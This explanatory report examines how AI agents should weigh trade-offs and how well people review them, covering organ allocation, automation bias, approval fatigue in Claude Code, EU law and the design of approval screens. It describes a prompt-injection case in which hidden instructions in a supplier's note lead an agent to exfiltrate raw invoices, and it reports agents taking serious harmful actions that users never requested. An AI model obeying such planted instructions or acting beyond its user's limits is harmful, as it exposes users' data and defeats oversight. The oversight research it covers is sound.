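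In that version, a computer searched for weights that would reduce deaths without increasing the current burden of travel. This is the same kind of rule as "at most 85 minutes, then the most scenic". The researchers had already made a value judgement by capping the burden of travel at its current level, since a looser limit might have saved more lives. Bertsimas and colleagues left that judgement open by presenting the whole curve.

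In its *Update on continuous distribution of livers and intestines*, OPTN also invited the public to take part in an exercise to rank the attributes behind the score. The exercise used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which participants compare attributes two at a time and say how much more one matters than the other. With only two attributes, someone who considers urgency three times as important as travel gives urgency a weight of 75% and travel 25%.

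Asking the public makes the weights more legitimate, because patients and donors' families can influence a rule that affects them. But what "three times as important" means, like the traveller's percentages, depends on the range each attribute covers, such as whether travel varies by 50 miles or by 2,000. Asking the public could therefore produce weights that few participants would endorse if they saw the results. Showing people the likely deaths and travel distances under several rules would better test what they want.

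Faster software makes that more practical. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes similar work on kidneys, in which a new algorithm cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. Researchers could then simulate thousands of policies. They also built a website where committee members could analyse the results and run the optimisation themselves, which makes members less dependent on someone else's shortlist.

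The liver committee planned to start using mathematical optimisation to help with its decisions (OPTN, 2024). But in July 2025, its chair told members that the Health Resources and Services Administration, a federal agency, had directed the network to pause work on continuous distribution (OPTN, 2025). Members worried about losing momentum. One drawback of keeping such decisions with public bodies, as the pause shows, is that work can stop for reasons unrelated to the quality of the analysis. The pause also shows that someone outside the technical work had the authority to stop it, as the argument from legitimacy requires.

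Liver allocation combines several of the arrangements. People take months or years to choose from a menu of rules, and the chosen rule then serves as a standing instruction that ranks the patients for each liver within moments. The rule has to be chosen in advance because a donated liver can't be kept on ice long enough for a consultation.

### What should decide between the arrangements

Kozlovski argues that whether people should delegate a choice to an AI agent depends on the structure of the values involved. They can delegate a choice that has a right answer, however important it is, but should make the hard choices themselves. He rejects the most obvious test, the size of the stakes, which would let people delegate choices about toothpaste but not about marriage. People already let AI systems trade shares, assess loans and drive cars, and he thinks they can be right to do so. He also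 rejects a division between personal and impersonal decisions. If an agent could identify the best job for someone, it would be absurd for that person to ignore the answer just because the decision was personal.

Relying on structure alone gives odd results, though. An agent could buy a house without asking if one house was clearly better, but would have to ask the user to settle every toss-up between two desserts. This approach also assumes that agents can tell which choices are hard, and there is little evidence that they can. Kozlovski's test works when the reason to involve a person is that they have to make up their mind. Another reason to involve them is that the agent may be wrong about what they want, and in that case the stakes matter a great deal.

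The earlier calculation of what a question is worth shows why. An agent that was 99% sure of the traveller's priorities gained only 0.004 by asking, less than the 0.05 lost through the interruption. If 100 times as much were at stake, the agent would gain 0.4 by asking and still lose only 0.05. It should then ask, even though it is just as confident and the choice has a right answer.

Whether the agent should ask first also depends on how easily the choice can be undone. It can start driving and let the traveller object if they can turn off at the next junction, but it should ask before buying a non-refundable ticket. Sometimes people can make a decision more reversible, for instance by ordering 500 boxes from a new supplier before signing a three-year contract. A series of reversible choices can still have a result that is hard to undo, such as a supplier going out of business because the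 agent stopped buying from it.

Chang and Wang disagree about whether machines have time to leave hard choices to people. Chang wants a machine facing a hard choice to stop and wait for a person. Wang replies that this is often impossible or self-defeating, and would focus on agents that don't have to choose very often or fast. For urgent decisions, Wang expects developers and users to face difficult trade-offs of their own.

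The liver system suggests that the two positions are closer than they seem, because people can make the hard choice before an urgent case arrives. A passenger could choose between a gentle ride and a fast one before the car sets off. Choosing in advance meets Chang's demand only for conflicts that somebody foresaw, though. When an unexpected one comes up at 70 miles an hour, the car has to act, and Wang is right that waiting for an answer could be the most dangerous option.

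A trade-off's effects on other people matter more for whom an agent should ask than for when it should ask. Even if a self-driving car had plenty of time to ask its passenger, the passenger's consent would not make it legitimate to put a cyclist at greater risk. Regulators have to set at least the outer limits on such risks.

Nearly all these considerations favour letting the traveller choose the holiday route. The traveller bears most of the consequences, can usually turn back, and has time to compare three roads. A short list of options is enough, or a coin toss if the traveller is torn and doesn't want to think about it. On the daily commute, the same person can leave the choice entirely to the agent.

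The purchasing agent can reorder from approved suppliers within signed limits, while a manager chooses new suppliers from a menu and tries them with small orders. The board, rather than the manager, should decide how much the company pays to cut emissions. Choosing B over A costs five cents more per box and avoids 200 g of emissions, which is $250 a tonne before counting any benefit from B's lower reject rate. If the board is willing to pay up to $300 a tonne, the agent can choose B over A on every order until the board changes that figure.

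## How well people review and correct agents' decisions

Approval, menus and supervision all depend on a person being able to improve an agent's decision by reviewing it. To improve a trade-off, the reviewer needs to see the options the agent rejected, have time to compare them, have a view on which aims matter more, and be able to change the result.

Suppose that on the first day of the holiday the agent shows the traveller one line, "Motorway, 60 minutes", above a button marked "Approve". The traveller may have plenty of time and love scenery, but the screen doesn't show the coast road. Refusing the motorway wouldn't select the coast road either, so they would have to write a new instruction without knowing what to ask for.

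*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for human control. The system's behaviour should respond to the person's reasons, and people should be able to trace that behaviour to someone who understood and could influence it. The approval button records the traveller's consent, but the first condition isn't met, because the agent would have proposed the motorway whether or not the traveller cared about scenery.

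The traveller would find it easier to catch an error than to notice a trade-off they would have made differently. If the agent had planned the drive for the wrong day, the proposal would show the wrong date. A proposal to take the motorway contains nothing false, so the traveller has to wonder whether they would prefer something else. Most research on human review measures how well people catch errors, because researchers can score that against a right answer. This research is still relevant to trade-offs, because someone who approves a plainly wrong proposal is unlikely to question a debatable one.

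### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to make errors of commission, when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. A manager might sign a bad packaging order because the agent recommended it, or forget to ask about emissions because the agent's summary left them out. Errors of omission are a particular danger when an agent trades off aims, because an aim missing from its objective may well be missing from its summary too.

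*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 1999 flight study in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations.

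People can also trust a machine too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) discusses algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgement even when the evidence clearly shows the algorithm is more accurate. Judges in Kentucky, for example, at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A good reviewer therefore has to know when to trust the agent, which is harder than trusting it more, or less, in every case.

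### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a manager reviews an agent's order.

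Hedges' g divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the results. By this measure, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If results follow a bell curve, a typical person with help would outperform about 74% of people without it. But people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) for decisions among a fixed set of options, the kind of task an agent faces when it picks a supplier.

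The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, with a g of −0.54. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same interface for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
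| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. People could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so they often overruled the AI when it was right.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

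The same team found the same pattern with generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature, select 420 papers and extract 1,955 measurements. People with AI help again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the measurements included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). This estimated loss is larger than the one from 2024, but the difference may not be real, because the margins of error overlap and the studies are almost entirely different. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

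The new analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that when a company buys something, a manager could sensibly set the priorities and leave the search to the agent. The agent is usually better at finding and comparing hundreds of suppliers, while the company's staff usually know better what the company cares about. People probably add least by rechecking the agent's arithmetic.

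People and AI together can outperform either alone if they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because their errors tended to cancel out. A reviewer who sees the agent's answer before forming their own may lose this advantage, because they are likely to repeat its mistakes.

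### How people supervise the agents they use

Much of the data on how people supervise agents outside the laboratory comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, many of them with Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

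Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving every action (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in when necessary (being "on the loop"). The figures would also fit users who had stopped watching and stepped in only when something visibly broke. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements, which is the closest category to revising a trade-off.

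People were less involved in harder tasks. They were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, so mistakes could usually be undone. The share could be much higher for an agent that buys non-refundable tickets.

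In August, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would by default stop asking for approval of each action, and gave stronger evidence of inattention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone proves little, because careful reviewers would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured.

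Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people pay less and less attention to what they approve. The testers were not protecting their own code, and Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, so people at work may do better than 13.6%. Even so, the testers failed to reject more than 80% of dangerous commands in the first few minutes, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

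Many approval requests also give people little information about the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products just ask "Allow this action?", and that the most common kind of request shows a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handled users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do.

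Habitual approval can also mislead an agent that learns from its user. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than a preference. Suppose a traveller who is happy with the motorway approves it 99% of the time, and the agent assumes that an unhappy traveller would approve it only 20% of the time. Each approval then multiplies the agent's odds that the traveller is happy by about 5, and three approvals multiply them by about 120. But if unhappy travellers actually approve it 90% of the time out of habit, three approvals should multiply the odds by only about 1.3, so the agent would be almost certain of a preference with hardly any evidence for it.

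### Judging between values

What the machine shows might change how even a careful reviewer weighs the aims. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* with 2,140 people in the United States who were not recruited for expertise. Some decided whether to release defendants before trial, weighing the risk of a new arrest or missed court date against the defendant's liberty. Others decided on government loans for home improvements, weighing the risk of default against the benefits to low-income applicants.

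An algorithm's risk score could change how risky a person thinks an applicant is, or how much that risk matters to them when they make a decision. Earlier studies compared decisions made with and without a score, which cannot separate these two effects. Green and Chen estimated how likely participants were to refuse a loan or detain a defendant at each level of risk the participants perceived. If the score only improved people's predictions, applicants who seemed equally risky would have the same chance of a loan whether or not the participant had seen a score.

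The score made predictions more accurate, but it also changed the trade-off by leading participants to give more weight to risk, which no one had told them to do. Participants who saw the score were more reluctant to lend at every level of perceived risk, and this reduced government aid by 8.3%. In the pretrial cases, they reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. The participants were lay people making simulated decisions, but Green and Chen argue that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases.

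An approval screen for a purchasing agent could have a similar effect. If it shows the price to the cent but omits emissions, the manager may give price more weight than they otherwise would. The agent's screen would then have influenced how the manager judges the agent's trade-off.

Few experiments let people choose between an AI system's trade-offs. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) comes close. It built three advisers from each participant's own values. Across eight everyday dilemmas, one adviser matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons. Participants said which adviser they would rather ask, and then which, if any, they would consult, allow to draft a message or allow to act for them. This design can test whether people who delegate care about an agent's reasons as well as its choices.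 The reasons could matter to a traveller, for example, because an agent that takes the coast road for its low cost will change routes if a toll is introduced.

People can also misjudge which agent better matches their priorities. In the lottery experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, participants chose between an agent that worked from their written instructions and one that worked from their past decisions. Of these participants, 82% delegated to the agent they expected to match their choices at least as well as the other. Those who chose the agent that used their instructions believed, on average, that it predicted their choices better, but it actually predicted them worse.

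### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the loan experiment with Chen, thinks rules requiring human review can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies on government use of algorithms and argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies still make a faulty or controversial algorithm look safe to adopt, because an official is supposed to catch its mistakes. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

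Working conditions add to the problem. Hindi (2025, *Green*) reports Green's point that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. An official with three minutes per case may have the legal power to overrule the algorithm but too little time to judge whether they should.

Green would rely on institutions instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

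His argument concerns governments, but companies that sell agents could use customers' approval in the same way. If a customer complains that an agent booked a room that cost $146 more than necessary, the company can reply that the customer tapped "Approve". The company would then be shifting responsibility to the customer, even if the agent never showed them a cheaper room.

But people do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline with the help of a risk score. Some of the scores were wrong, and the staff overrode many of the wrong ones. They had information from the call, so they could form a view without the score. This suggests that oversight can work when reviewers have independent knowledge, which someone looking at one proposed order usually lacks. Green's proposal would allow such oversight if there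 is evidence that the particular form works.

Another reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy, such as protecting a traveller's authority over their own trip. This reply is much weaker for Green's cases, in which an official decides about somebody else. A defendant gains little from a judge's power to overrule a risk score if the judge uses that power badly.

Institutional review also may not be able to replace individual review completely. A public body can examine the rule for ranking liver patients before anyone uses it, but it can't foresee every faulty record, so someone still has to be able to stop the process when a patient's file is obviously wrong. Green's objection is strongest where a rule relies on that person to fix a bad trade-off case by case, not just to catch errors.

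### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the system.

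Awareness alone may not help much. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even though they knew someone was evaluating them. Article 14 is stronger on letting people change the result, since it covers reversing an output as well as refusing it, but it doesn't specifically require the system to show the options it rejected.

These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to high-risk systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope.

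Even then, Article 14 will not normally cover a shopping or travel agent, because the law doesn't class ordinary purchases and bookings as high-risk. Euronews (2025) lists analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk uses. The rules would not apply to a company's purchasing agent when it chose packaging, but they would probably apply to an agent the company used to shortlist job applicants.

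Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

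Under official guidance, a company can't escape the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee click "Approve". The guidance requires oversight to be more than a "token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. These requirements are close to two of the reviewer's needs, power and a view of their own.

Article 22 will rarely help someone whose agent books the wrong hotel. Getting a room with a poor view is not comparable to having an online credit application refused, which is one of the regulation's own examples. A lawyer could argue that every purchase has a legal effect because it creates a contract, but an exception probably applies when a user asked an agent to buy something, because the user consented to the processing or the service requires it. The user could then ask for human intervention, but by then the booking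 might be non-refundable. So neither article does much to protect users of everyday shopping or travel agents from bad trade-offs, and the quality of the review depends mostly on how companies design it.

### Design changes and their measured effects

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much better people review an agent when they can see more. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

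The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and assigned each person to one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
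| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence seemed to help further, by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. People also found both fuller screens much more demanding than the short description. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without the consequence statement.

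The fuller screens also made people refuse more legitimate requests. With the consequence statement, reviewers refused about 76% of unsafe requests and 14% of legitimate ones. At those rates, if only one request in 100 were unsafe, they would refuse about 18 legitimate requests for each unsafe one they caught. The ratio is almost the same with the short description, because people refused fewer requests of both kinds. If nearly every request were legitimate, real users would probably become less suspicious, so they would refuse fewer legitimate requests but miss more unsafe ones.

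Asking less often is another way to use attention better. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends every action to a person can be less safe than one that sends only a few, because a tired reviewer approves whatever comes next. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of when this would happen. Suppose a session has 100 requests, and the user catches 17% of dangerous ones in the first half and 5% in the second. A user asked about every request catches 11% on average. If a filter sends the user only the ten most suspicious requests, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones, the user catches 17% of that 90%, or about 15% of all dangerous requests. Filtering catches more if at least 65% of the dangerous requests reach the user.

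Anthropic went further and let an automated check block risky actions itself. The check blocked 89% of the same commands that Anthropic had shown the testers, and its success rate did not fall during a session. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers rejected six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the automated check alone. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own settings, so other differences between the sessions may explain part of that gap.

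Hossain and colleagues also tested an automated monitor that tracked where each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Automated checks of this kind take some control away from the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, found that the usual alternative to constantly asking users for permission is to have a language model approve actions, and that users may have little or no control over it. Such a check can recognise a command that deletes a database, but it can't determine whether a manager would pay five cents more per box to halve the number of rejects unless the manager has said so.

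Other changes aim to make people think for themselves. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research showing that people over-rely on AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task, but can otherwise increase over-reliance. For example, an agent's choice of supplier would be easier to check from a short table of prices, reject rates and emissions than from a paragraph praising the supplier. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should also show whether the user can undo the action, so that people can focus on actions they can't undo.

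There is much less evidence on showing people the options an agent rejected. Neither Hossain and colleagues' screens nor Anthropic's planted commands included them. The closest evidence is that Claude Code users rejected 3% of its requests for single actions but 39% of the plans it proposed. A plan shows the whole approach before the work starts, so users can object to its priorities as well as its mistakes. But plans may also contain more to object to, and Anthropic did not report why people rejected them.

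Agents also offer alternatives even when no rule requires it. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, Claude Code's most common reason for stopping was to give the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while requests for approval or confirmation accounted for 11%. Anthropic did not measure whether the users who chose between approaches got results they preferred.
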